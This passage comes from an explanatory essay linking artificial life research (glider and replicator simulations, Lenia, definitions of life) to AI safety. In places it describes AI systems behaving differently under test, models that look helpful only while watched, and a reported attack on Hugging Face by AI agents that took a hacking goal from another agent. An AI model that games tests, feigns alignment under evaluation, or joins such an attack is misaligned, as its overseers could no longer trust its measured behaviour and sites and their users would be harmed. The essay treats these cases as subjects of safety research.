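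They found that every system has at least one permissible attribution, possibly a trivial one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, proved a stronger result for deterministic systems, whose behaviour involves no randomness. For each of these, there is an imagined environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof attributes to the system the belief that if it ever does anything other than what it in fact does, it will lose all chance of success forever. A random system can't be uniquely optimal in this way, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do just as well.

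This is the formal counterpart of the utility function that makes a glider a perfect maximiser. McGregor and colleagues call it a kind of no-go theorem because it is an obstacle to any test for identifying agents by a special feature of their behaviour. An earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues tried to distinguish agents from devices, but it assumed that somebody had already defined the two classes.

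Their framework also shows how easily a goal can look like a belief. Suppose a lost hiker needs at least one distress signal to get through. She has sent one by radio, which probably works, but she can't tell whether anyone received it. If the radio works, she is already safe. Her next choice matters only if it is broken, so she should fire her flare. An observer who assumes she updates her beliefs in the ordinary way might still take her to be 90% confident that the radio works. But she would also behave this way if she were certain it was broken. McGregor and colleagues prove that beliefs updated as if success had not yet happened always remain permissible for an optimal system.

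That guarantee can fail when the system has limits. Suppose a driver must take the second of two exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He fails if he always turns off or never does, but if he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time. The best memoryless behaviour is therefore random, and McGregor and colleagues show for a version of this problem that no attribution follows their update rule.

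The framework lacks Dennett's requirement that the description be useful. It cannot rank an agent's belief that it must do exactly what it does below a more sensible belief, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that attributing the first belief would ever help explain a real agent. They suspect that limits on memory and computation could provide the ranking. This seems the right place to look, because a goal that takes as long to state as the behaviour it is meant to explain doesn't explain anything.

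### Whose norms they are

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to Conant and Ashby's claim that a good regulator must be a model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) had reached a related result under stronger assumptions. In the newer theorem, an observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of system and environment. The system is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the system and environment never leave once inside it. An observer can interpret any such system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them.

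These beliefs can contain very little information. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. A thermostat switches the heater on when the room falls to 20 degrees and off when it reaches 24. The thermostat's "on" state roughly amounts to the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and its "off" state to the belief that it is between 21 and 24. A system can also regulate with a belief that never changes, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for agents that seem to manage without a model, such as Beer's circle-catcher.

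They say explicitly that the observer supplies the good set, which isn't a physical property of the system. The observer might base it on a robot's specification or a guess about an animal's evolution, and another observer might attribute different norms and beliefs. Unlike Abel and colleagues, who consider the choice of a frame arbitrary, they don't consider the observer's choice arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible exist in the system's dynamics.

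Enactivists reject the first part of this, since under the 2009 definition an agent's norms come from its own self-production. The glider gives their view some support. Once someone decides how strictly to define survival, Beer's derivation yields a good set from the glider's own organisation, without anyone deciding what the glider is for. The coin counter has nothing comparable, so an enactivist would conclude that it has no norms and that there is no fact about which interpretation is right.

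The interpretationists' best reply is that self-maintenance alone doesn't determine a system's beliefs. Even if survival fixes the good set, there can be many sets of states that the system never leaves, and each gives different beliefs.

However, knowing a system's goal narrows down what it might believe. Suppose the coin counter, at (4, 2), pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss is heads. If we know that it is trying to make money on average and that its belief is some Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *k*), then *k* can't be more than 2, because with any larger *k* it would value the ticket at less than 60 cents. If we don't know its goal, it might have a *k* of 10 and simply like to gamble. So if enactivists are right that some systems have norms of their own, those norms would help an observer work out what the systems believe.

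### What a safety researcher could infer

Researchers mostly lack this help with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer what a dog believes about unattended food from its behavior because we know what dogs want. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both the beliefs and the drives. To label a false answer as a lie when testing a lie detector, they have to know that the model believed something else. According to the paper, the best evidence is an agent caught acting against what it claims to believe.

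The no-go theorem is less of a problem for safety than it looks, because two interpretations that both fit everything a system would do in every situation must predict the same behaviour. The real difficulty is that nobody knows what a system would do in every situation. A model that behaves well in a thousand tests might be trying to help, or trying to look helpful while it is being tested, and the two interpretations predict different behaviour only outside the tests. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the similar point that circumstances can keep a system from doing what it is capable of, so its behaviour alone may not reveal its agency.

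Examining a system's internal states would help here, because an interpretation that assigns beliefs to those states also predicts what will happen if someone changes them. Changing the coin counter's state from (4, 2) to (2, 4), for example, should make it guess tails. If a state in a language model changed with the evidence and affected the model's choices as the corresponding belief would, a researcher could use it to predict and influence the model, even if other interpretations also fitted. But checking the consistency condition requires knowing how every internal state responds to every input, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption even for simple machines. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still asks mathematicians to supply, among other things, precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that could be used to measure an AI system.

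If the enactive view implies that a model has no norms of its own, that is a reason not to expect the model to protect itself for its own sake. But it doesn't help predict what the model will do with a goal it has been given. Levine's example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from any human. The site's defenders would have needed only to treat the agents as wanting to get in, and to expect them to try another route when one was blocked. Whether the goal was really the agents' own would matter more if they kept passing it on after its source had gone, because the goal would then be maintaining itself.

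## Self-replicators and lifelike patterns that arise unplanned

Engineers built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although no human gave them the goal of attacking it. In some artificial life simulations, the programmer supplies only a rule and a random starting state, and organised structures appear that nobody designed. If goal-directed systems can appear in the same way, developers might produce one with a process they set up for another purpose.

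### Persisting, copying and acting

People call a pattern "lifelike" because it persists, copies itself or acts, and each of these can happen without the others. A block in the Game of Life only persists, while a mule persists and acts but doesn't copy itself. "Acts" here roughly follows the 2009 definition of agency, in which a system changes how it interacts with its surroundings to counter a threat to itself.

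Copying can take very little. In simulations that Walter Fontana published in 1990, functions took one another as input, and their outputs joined the population. The identity function, which returns whatever it receives, often took over completely, because two copies of it produce a third. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, note that one can consider this a trivial replicator. A replicator doesn't have to last, either. In their own simulations, a program that copies itself can lose its code in its next encounter, but by then its copies may be elsewhere. (Whether copying is enough to make something alive is a separate question.)

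### Gliders on a random board

Gliders are the simplest case of something that arises unaided and persists. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020) examined how the density of gliders changes over time on boards that start at random. He explained the changes by three processes: gliders form, persist and get destroyed. In outline,

gliders at the next step = (gliders now × share that survive) + gliders that form from other cells.

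Nearly all the gliders that people see in a run must have formed later, from debris, because a random board starts with few gliders and very few of those survive. If each cell has an even chance of starting on, the chance that a given position holds one of the sixteen glider configurations, with its 22 cells all in the right state, is 16/2<sup>22</sup>, or 1 in 262,144. A board of a million cells therefore starts with about four gliders. Every pattern of surroundings is equally likely on such a board, so Beer's later count of the surroundings a glider can survive applies directly. By that count, only about one glider in 800 survives the first step.

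As the board thins out, a glider has fewer things to run into, but there is also less activity to produce new gliders. A glider helps make other gliders only by accident, when it hits something, whereas each copy of a replicator can make more copies.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

The best-known early experiments with self-copying programs began with a hand-written replicator. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, copies of his program competed for memory and processor time, and mutations produced parasites that used other programs' code to reproduce. Avida, a later system, gave programs extra running time for doing useful computations. Both can show how replicators evolve but not how the first one appears. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits John Koza with noticing that random search can find self-replicating Lisp programs.

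Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without a replicator and without any score for programs to improve. They mainly used BFF, their extension of a deliberately minimal programming language called Brainfuck. It has ten instructions, which move two pointers along the memory, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, add or subtract one, and repeat a loop. Every other byte value does nothing when a program reaches it. The simulation works like this:

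1. Fill a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes.
2. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
3. Run the result as a single program. Instructions and data share the same memory, so the code can overwrite itself or its partner.
4. Cut the result in half and return both halves to the soup.

In each epoch, this happens to programs throughout the soup, and a few random mutations usually occur too. A random program contains only two or three instructions on average, so most early encounters have little effect. But if a program contains a loop that copies its own bytes over its partner, two copies return to the soup. One replicator copied itself backwards, but the copy still matched the original because its code was a palindrome.

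To detect a takeover, the researchers measured how much of the soup's order comes from relations between bytes. They took the entropy of the individual bytes and subtracted the compressed size of the soup, both in bits per byte. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and don't compress, so a random soup scores about 0. A soup filled with copies of one program, whose 64 bytes all differ, has an entropy of 6 bits per byte but compresses to almost nothing, so it scores nearly 6. The researchers also gave every byte a label, which programs copied along with the byte. The number of different labels fell sharply in a takeover, and in one run the researchers used the labels to trace the first replicator to about epoch 2,355.

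They ran each of the following versions 1,000 times:

| Version | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 epochs | About 40% |
| The same, without mutation | About 40% |
| Without mutation, and with a fixed sequence of pairings | About 50% |
| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one handwritten replicator, 128 epochs | 22% |

The last two rows together give an estimate of how many soups contained a replicator early on. A replicator present at the start would have had time to take over within 128 epochs, but even the handwritten one usually failed to. If other replicators do about as well, the three takeovers in 1,000 short runs suggest that roughly 14 of those soups contained a replicator at or near the start, which is far too few to account for the 40%.

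Replicators also took over in other settings. On a two-dimensional grid, where programs met only their neighbours, the replicators spread in a wave. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself onto the partner program, and replicators took over in nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. Replicators also arose with the instruction sets of two real processors, the Z80 and the 8080.

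SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, produced no self-replicators. The shortest one the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. They designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but after billions of executions the soup was still almost completely random. When they added a replicator by hand, its copies often took over quickly. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal, but they don't have a theory that predicts which languages will produce replicators.

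### Finding a replicator and spreading it

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, not because of random starts or mutations. But their measure detected only takeovers by replicators, which require programs to interact even if the first replicator arose from a random start or a mutation.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a paper from an overlapping team at Google, tested programs individually. Their detector pairs a program with random bytes, runs the pair, and repeats this with the resulting copy for five generations. If at least 48 of the 64 bytes come through reliably, the program counts as a replicator. They then compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

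| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random, every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with the mix of bytes that a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, half instructions and half inactive bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

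(The value 64 helps because it makes it easy to place the two pointers exactly one program length apart.)

Generating whole new programs changes far more bytes than an encounter in the soup does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing each byte of existing programs with a probability of 1 in 200. With the best mix of byte values, this still took only 1.9 million programs. With all byte values equally likely, it took 950 million, almost 200 times as many as the soup took.

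Interaction finds replicators much better than untuned mutation does, but a person who knows which bytes are instructions can do better still with a simple random procedure. Much of the soup's advantage plausibly comes from making instructions more common. Knierim and colleagues no longer regard interaction in BFF as an unusually powerful search method, or as a good model of how organisms recombine their genes.

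They also tested whether replicators needed to assemble themselves from smaller pieces that had already spread, by cancelling any encounter that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but no longer took over. In BFF, then, a replicator's first appearance and its spread have different causes.

### When replicators also have a task

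*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) added a task to a soup of 524,288 random Z80 programs, each 32 bytes long, divided among 32 regions. Each region had its own polynomial. A program that calculated it correctly for three test inputs was certain to interact with another program, instead of having a 30% chance, but it still had to copy itself.

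The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves. As they spread, they replaced programs that could calculate, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free for arithmetic. Because these later replicators withstood mutation better, they took over even without the tasks, but the tasks sped up the change considerably.

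The way the researchers set up the world also affected whether programs solved harder polynomials. Programs in regions that never exchanged programs solved linear polynomials at most, while those in regions with occasional contact solved quadratic and cubic ones. Programs also solved more of the harder tasks when the researchers did the copying for them. Someone who only wants capable programs therefore has little reason to rely on replication arising by chance.

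The most interesting result for AI safety came from a penalty on running time that applied only during the test. For the test, the researchers placed the input, a number from 0 to 15, in a part of the processor called register D, which always held zero in ordinary encounters. In a minority of simulations, programs evolved to stop early only when register D wasn't zero, so they behaved differently under test, though nobody had selected for that directly.

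### Lenia

Replicators in a soup don't move around or avoid danger. Lenia, which Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced in 2018, has patterns that look much more like animals. It is a continuous cellular automaton, in which a cell's state can be any number from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, each cell follows the rule

new state = old state + *G*(*u*), cut off at 0 and 1,

where *u* is a weighted sum of the states around the cell and *G*, the growth function, determines how much the cell gains or loses. The Game of Life is a special case. Let *u* be the number of neighbours that are on, and let *G* be +1 if *u* is three, 0 if it is two and −1 otherwise. Lenia allows much larger neighbourhoods and smoother growth functions.

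Most choices of weights and growth function make everything die out or spread across the grid. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) describes Lenia's structures as hard to find by hand and uses an automated search instead. The moving patterns people found by hand often died when they hit something.

In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns that could survive obstacles. They added a second grid containing obstacles that destroyed any matter touching them. A pattern could detect an obstacle only through this damage.

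The search adjusted the parameters of both the starting pattern and the rule that governed how it changed. It recorded every set of parameters it tried and where the resulting pattern ended up. It repeatedly picked a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern had reached, started from the recorded parameters that had come closest, and adjusted them so that the matter would form a disk at the target after 50 steps. The more distant targets lay among obstacles, whose positions changed at random from run to run.

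### How much the patterns could survive

Hamon and colleagues measured a pattern's robustness by running it 50 times for 2,000 steps, each time with 23 obstacles in random places and one directly in its path. Robustness is the share of runs that ended with a single compact pattern. They called a pattern a sensorimotor agent if it held together, moved and had a robustness of at least 0.95. They based this on Beer's test of which surroundings a glider survives, but Lenia allows far too many surroundings to test them all. A score of 0.95 therefore shows robustness only to obstacles like those in the search.

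| | Hamon and colleagues' search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation runs | About 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| With a robustness of about 0.95 or more | 261 | 20 |

The directed search found thirteen times as many robust patterns as the random search. But two-thirds of the random search's moving patterns were robust, compared with just over half of the directed search's. The main difficulty seems to have been finding a pattern that moves and holds together at all. The directed search produced faster patterns. Its patterns were less robust when the search did not include obstacles.

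Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same study, describe how the ten best patterns coped with conditions that the search had not included:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 48 obstacles | Almost all survived |
| Moving obstacles | Survived moderate speeds, had trouble with high ones |
| Cells that update at different times | All survived |
| Random noise in the cells | Survived up to a certain level, then fell apart |
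| A smaller pattern made of fewer cells | Mostly worked, with some deaths at 15% of the original size |
| A different starting pattern | Noise rarely mattered, but small or symmetrical disks often died |

These are the best ten of several hundred, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. But their range is impressive given that the search runs lasted only 50 steps.

Some patterns interacted in unexpected ways. Several stayed separate when they met others of the same kind, although the search had always run them alone. Hamon and colleagues suggest that because the search had discouraged excessive growth, the rule also stopped a pattern from merging with its neighbour. Other patterns travelled in pairs, and some collisions produced a third pattern that grew to full size.

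It is less clear that the patterns are agents. A rubber ball rolling through a field of pegs also holds together, moves and survives, although it doesn't have to regrow parts destroyed by obstacles, as the patterns do. When the researchers deleted part of one pattern by hand, it changed direction. This response to damage, which a glider lacks, brings the patterns closer to the 2009 definition. But the test measures only survival, so it can't distinguish regulation from sturdiness. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that several of their analyses are subjective or rely on empirical estimates, and leave more formal definitions of agency to future work.

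### Other ways of finding lifelike patterns

Changing the physics can make lifelike patterns easier to find. *Flow-Lenia* (2022) conserves the total amount of matter, so a pattern can't vanish or grow without limit. Almost all the patterns that form are compact, and even a random search of the parameters finds moving creatures. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) lets matter carry its own version of the rule, so creatures with different rules can share one grid. The paper also measures how the mixture evolves.

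Another approach is to use an AI model to evaluate the results. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used a model trained on images and text to evaluate videos of simulations, including Lenia, the Game of Life and flocks of simulated birds. The search looked for simulations that matched a description, kept producing something new or differed from one another, and found previously unseen Lenia patterns. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) developed this into a search for continual novelty. Such a model is a good way to find things that look alive to people, because people produced its training material. But it evaluates only the video, so it could give a high score to something that falls apart when disturbed.

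Perturbation tests address that problem. In *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) studied a version of Lenia made of freely moving particles instead of cells. In each of 100 runs per setting, they let 200 particles settle, stretched the arrangement to twice its width, and watched what happened. Across the settings, they found 11 kinds of stable arrangement before the stretch. At one well-known setting, arrangements of three kinds all turned into the same rotating form after being stretched.

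Horibe and colleagues measured adaptivity by how much the final energy varied between runs and how much it fluctuated within a run. A shape they called the "worm" scored high on both. But adaptivity was supposed to concern survival, which neither number measures, and even boiling water fluctuates. The particles also can't disappear, so it is hard to specify what would count as the worm's death. Horibe and colleagues concede that they have not yet defined their measures correctly and that agency needs a different one. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) looks for early forms of cognition with another kind of perturbation, cutting Lenia creatures off from some of the information in their surroundings.

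### From toy worlds to trained systems

Gliders and BFF replicators arose without anyone selecting them, and neither acts in the sense used here. There is a better case that the Lenia patterns act, but they came from a search that rewarded reaching a target past obstacles. These examples therefore provide little evidence that goal-directed systems arise where nothing selects for what they can do.

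Training an AI system does involve selection, so the searches are a closer comparison than the soups. They show that selecting for one trait can produce others that nobody intended. Hamon and colleagues searched for patterns that could get past obstacles and also found patterns that kept their distance from one another. Cicala and colleagues penalised slow programs and got some that could distinguish a test from an ordinary encounter. A researcher who judged those programs' running time only by the test would have misjudged it, even though the programs weren't trying to mislead anyone. An AI system could cause the same problem whether or not it had a goal.

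The simulations don't show how likely an unplanned goal is to arise. Replicators are possible in BFF, Forth and SUBLEQ, but they took over in 40% of BFF runs, nearly all Forth runs and no SUBLEQ runs. Nobody could have predicted those rates from the rules. The best guess is that they depend on how short a replicator can be. The equivalent for AI would be how simple a goal-directed system is compared with other systems that score equally well in training, and nobody knows how to measure that for a large neural network. Hamon and colleagues think that simulated worlds like theirs could inform the debate about large AI models, but they call the transfer of insights "far from trivial".

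No replicator arose in billions of SUBLEQ executions, yet replicators often spread quickly once somebody put one in. Similarly, a long training run in which no harmful goal appears doesn't show what would happen if a group of AI agents received one from outside, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

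## The unresolved definition of life

A self-copying program in a soup of random code can spread, mutate and evolve. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues counted how often such programs took over, but did not first decide whether the programs were alive. Artificial life researchers have usually worked this way. They can measure whether a pattern copies itself or gets past an obstacle even though, nearly four decades after the Los Alamos workshop, they still disagree about what life is, as do biologists and philosophers. An appendix to *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135 definitions, the earliest from 1855. Mariscal observes in *Life* that most people avoid the issue, for example by ignoring marginal cases.

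### The main definitions and their awkward cases

| Kind of definition | What makes something alive | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic | It takes in energy and materials and uses them to keep going | A fire does this, while a virus outside a cell doesn't |
| Thermodynamic | It creates and maintains order | A crystal does this |
| Self-organising | Its parts form patterns without a central controller | Some chemical mixtures do this in a dish |
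| Evolutionary | It can evolve by natural selection | A mule can't reproduce |
| Autopoietic | It produces itself and its own boundary | A block in the Game of Life does this, on one reading |

Cleland and Chyba (2002) point out in *Defining 'Life'* that anyone who defends one of these definitions by dismissing the awkward case as unimportant is adding a criterion the definition didn't mention.

The evolutionary definition has been especially influential among origin-of-life researchers. In the biochemist Gerald Joyce's 1994 wording, life is "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". According to Walker's *Life doesn't have to be biological*, the definition came from a working group organised by the manager of NASA's Exobiology Program, and people often call it NASA's working definition.

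Defining life by the capacity to evolve through natural selection makes sense only for populations, because no individual organism evolves this way. The mule is therefore less of a problem than it looks, since defenders of the definition can count it as a living thing because it belongs to, or came from, a population that evolves. Cleland and Chyba reply that separating "life" from "living entities" needs some justification beyond rescuing the definition. They also raise a harder case, in which the earliest cells had a metabolism and divided but couldn't copy themselves accurately enough to evolve. If explorers found such cells on another planet, few people would call them lifeless.

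The choice of definition can have practical consequences. In 1976, NASA's two Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of microbial metabolism. The head of the biology team later wrote that the results of one experiment, taken alone, would almost certainly have counted as presumptive evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that the soil's chemistry had produced the result. Without anyone intending it, that instrument had become a test for life under a biochemical definition rather than a metabolic one. Later work suggested that it could have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

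### Strong and weak artificial life

Supporters of strong artificial life agree with Langton that a program could literally be alive, while supporters of the weak version think programs can only imitate living things, though imitation may still be a good way to study them.

NASA's working definition of life excludes all computer programs because it requires life to be chemical. Without that requirement, there would be a good case for counting the programs in Ray's Tierra as alive, since they evolve. Ray regarded them as living creatures, but Boden argued that metabolism is necessary for life. Tierra's programs do use processor time, but they don't build the computer they run on or obtain the electricity for it.

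The disagreement is mostly about whether life depends only on how a system's processes are organised or also requires handling real energy and materials. If organisation is enough, a program with the right organisation is alive, just as a simulated calculator really adds. But if life requires real energy and materials, a simulated cell isn't alive, for the same reason that a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. Making the simulation more detailed can't settle this, because the two sides already agree about what the program does.

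### Cleland and Chyba's argument

Carol Cleland, a philosopher, and Christopher Chyba, a planetary scientist, argued that people were looking for a definition too early. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A definition spells out a concept that we already have. "Bachelor" means an unmarried man, and nobody needs an experiment to find that out.
2. This works for categories that depend on human interests. It doesn't work for natural kinds, categories whose members are determined by nature, such as water.
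3. Before molecular theory, people could describe water only by its observable properties, such as being wet, tasteless and thirst-quenching. Other substances could share these properties, and people disagreed about which ones were essential.
4. The discovery that water is H<sub>2</sub>O ended the disagreement. It came from a theory of matter, and nobody could have reached it by analysing the word "water".
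5. If life is a natural kind, we are in the same position as people before molecular theory, because we have no general theory of living systems.
6. Disputes about the definition will therefore continue until somebody develops one.

In an example of the third step, alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or strong water, because they thought the important property of water was its ability to dissolve things.

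Cleland and Chyba acknowledge that the fifth step is the least certain. They say that if life isn't a natural kind, its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. Cleland has argued for two decades that looking for a definition could even hold up the search for a theory. *¿Es la vida una clase natural?* (Alvarado, 2023) identifies the premise that life is a natural kind as the main support for her view.

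The argument is close to Langton's complaint that biologists have only one example of life to study. Cleland and Chyba likewise hope for new examples, from laboratories or other planets. But artificial life can't easily supply them in software, because a program is a second example of life only if it is alive, and people disagree about whether programs can be, whereas chemists had plenty of samples that everyone agreed were water.

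### Machery's dilemma

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2011) that defining life is either impossible or pointless, depending on which concept of life people want to define.

Researchers may want to define the everyday concept of life, but Machery argues from psychology that everyday concepts are almost never definitions. People recognise typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which would be odd if they were checking a list of necessary conditions. If "murder" were stored as "kill" plus some further conditions, people should take longer to process it, but experiments found no difference. According to the main psychological theories of concepts, people also don't treat any property as necessary for membership. If researchers discarded enough of people's judgements, a definition could still fit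 the rest, but discarding different judgements would produce different definitions.

Researchers in several sciences use the word "life", and they need different things from a scientific definition of it. Those who study the origin of life want a permissive definition that covers very simple systems. Supporters of strong artificial life should want a strict one, since showing that a program meets a permissive definition would convince nobody. A synthetic biologist can watch for evolution in a laboratory, but a Mars lander's mission is too short for that. Machery expects each science to end up with its own definition, in which case nothing would determine which one captures what life really is.

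He also points out that when one scientist proposes a definition of life and another objects that it would count a flame as alive, they can't both be relying on the same scientific concept, because that concept is what they disagree about. The objection has to appeal to the everyday concept of life. Cleland and Chyba make the same appeal when they use mules as a counterexample, even though they want a theory to answer what life is.

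### Working tools and matters of degree

Machery claims that even a word like "dog" resists definition. *Life's mechanism* (2020) replies that a long-winded definition that relies on outside information can still separate dogs from grey wolves with high confidence. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an imperfect definition is useless, but a weaker one to Machery, who allows that scientists may be able to define life for their own purposes.

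His conclusion that such definitions are pointless seems too strong, because it follows only if the purpose was to find the one true definition. Someone who designs a Mars lander has to decide what to test for, and a definition suited only to landers would be useful. Another option is to abandon the word altogether, which Cleland (2022) opposed in *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology*.

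Others reply that life comes in degrees. The biologist Daniel McShea expects it to turn out like happiness, with many dimensions that vary somewhat independently. He would rate earthworms as very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little and rocks negligibly. This view handles viruses well, but people can still disagree about which dimensions to include and how much each one counts. A critic who thinks metabolism matters most will still rank a self-copying program below a candle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests reading textbook definitions as descriptions of a typical living thing. Comparing something with a typical case requires an account of which similarities matter, how much, and why.

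### A survey of 68 experts

In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers from several fields to define life, ideally in three sentences or fewer. The 68 answers ranged from Andy Adamatzky's "Reproduction. with mutations" to Chris Fields's claim that to be alive is "to be considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive". Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of the survey, answered that life can exist in any environment that supports computation. The survey team classed Albantakis and six other respondents as opposing a strong definition.

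The answers were first sorted by hand. Life was a matter of degree in 54% of the definitions and depended at least partly on an observer in 43%. The most common theme, self-organisation and other dynamics, appeared in only 29%.

Next, they had three language models score how well each pair of definitions agreed, from −1 for incompatible to 1 for fully aligned. They averaged eighteen scores for each pair, then used a clustering program to sort the definitions into eight groups by similarity. The two largest groups contained 45 of the 68 definitions. A language model named one "Cognitive Autonomy" and the other "Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems". The first contains definitions involving goals and information processing, and the second contains definitions based on energy flow and self-maintenance.

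Bender and colleagues see an emerging consensus in these two groups, but the evidence for one is thin. They chose the experts themselves and say the sample doesn't represent any field, so a different list of names could have produced different groups. The three models each produced between seven and eleven groups, and their results all matched on whether to put two definitions together for only 54% of the pairs.

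The paper also describes life as "a continuous semantic landscape rather than discrete categorical states". But the map shows how similar the definitions are, not how similar living things are to non-living ones. Experts' definitions could vary continuously even if the boundary between living and non-living things were sharp. The emails behind the survey, published in full in *Defining Life* (Kofman, Adami and colleagues, 2026), contain plenty of open disagreement.

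### Is agency the same kind of problem?

The two problems are partly connected, because 17 of the 68 experts defined life in terms of autonomy, agency or goals. The physiologist Denis Noble's whole answer was "Life is self-creating agency". Some definitions of agency also depend on ideas that biologists developed to define life, so using each term to explain the other would be circular.

Machery's point about different sciences largely applies to agency too. Barandiaran and colleagues asked what gives a system norms of its own, while Krakovna and Kumar asked which patterns reliably bring about an outcome. Albantakis found that measures of autonomy could rank the same evolved agents differently. There is no obvious reason to expect these projects to converge on one definition, or to consider any of them a failure if they don't.

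Borderline cases also divide opinion about agency, as they do about life. People disagree about whether storms, thermostats and language models are agents, much as they disagree about whether fire and viruses are alive. Those who object that a definition would make a thermostat an agent are usually appealing to the everyday concept. If Machery is right about everyday concepts, no definition will fit all our intuitions about agents, and one counterintuitive result is weak evidence against a definition that is useful for some purpose.

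The analogy may fail because alignment researchers don't necessarily need to know what an agent is. Doctors can measure how fast a virus spreads, and vaccinate people against it, without deciding whether it is alive. Similarly, a safety researcher can test whether an AI system resists being switched off, finds another route when one is blocked, or copies itself to other computers. Each of these behaviors could be dangerous whether or not the system is an agent.

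However, such tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. A theory like the one Cleland and Chyba want would help with the others. Once chemists knew that a liquid was water, they could predict how it would behave at pressures they had never tested. Nobody yet knows whether agency is a natural kind. If it is, a system that resists shutdown in one way will probably resist in others, and a theory could explain which dangerous properties occur together. If it isn't, researchers will have to test for each property separately, because they will learn little about one from a system's success on a test for another.

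### Safety standards from a definition of life

Hossaini proposed in 2025 that AI safety should rely on measurable physical criteria derived from the definition of life. He starts from Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent as a system that reproduces and performs work cycles. He recommends engineering standards to stop machines from collecting energy directly from their surroundings, energy audits of digital systems to look for agents that have emerged unnoticed on the internet, and containment plans modelled on epidemic control.

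An advantage of these criteria is that an inspector can measure power consumption without determining a machine's goals. A machine that could fuel itself and build copies of itself would also be very hard to stop, so it makes sense to prevent that combination.

The definition excludes too much to serve as a general test for danger, though. Hossaini says that viruses aren't alive because they are inert outside cells, yet he compares the harm a self-reproducing robot might do to that of smallpox, which is a virus. His energy standard would also have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they ran on computers that people were already powering. An audit might reveal a large amount of unexplained computing, but not an agent that misused computing time its owners had given it. However, a ban on collecting energy directly would, if applied literally, cover a solar-powered weather station.

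Hossaini could avoid most of these problems by regulating the dangerous abilities directly. For instance, a standard could restrict machines that copy themselves without permission, whatever their source of power. It would apply to both computer viruses and self-building robots, and inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether either was alive.

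## What alignment research took from artificial life

Hossaini based his safety standards on a definition from artificial life, but other AI safety researchers have more often borrowed anecdotes from the field. The best known is about an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit that produced a steady signal, but sometimes designed one that picked up signals from nearby computers instead.

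Both fields study agents and their boundaries, so they could easily have reached similar ideas separately. A citation is good evidence that one field borrowed from the other, and much stronger evidence than resemblance alone.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target rate was 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the rate, but Layzell gave the algorithm only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. A computer set up each candidate as a real circuit and sampled its output for 2 milliseconds.

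A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so Layzell also rewarded any output at all, even noise, to get the search started. The score was

*a* + *k* · (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) · (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|),

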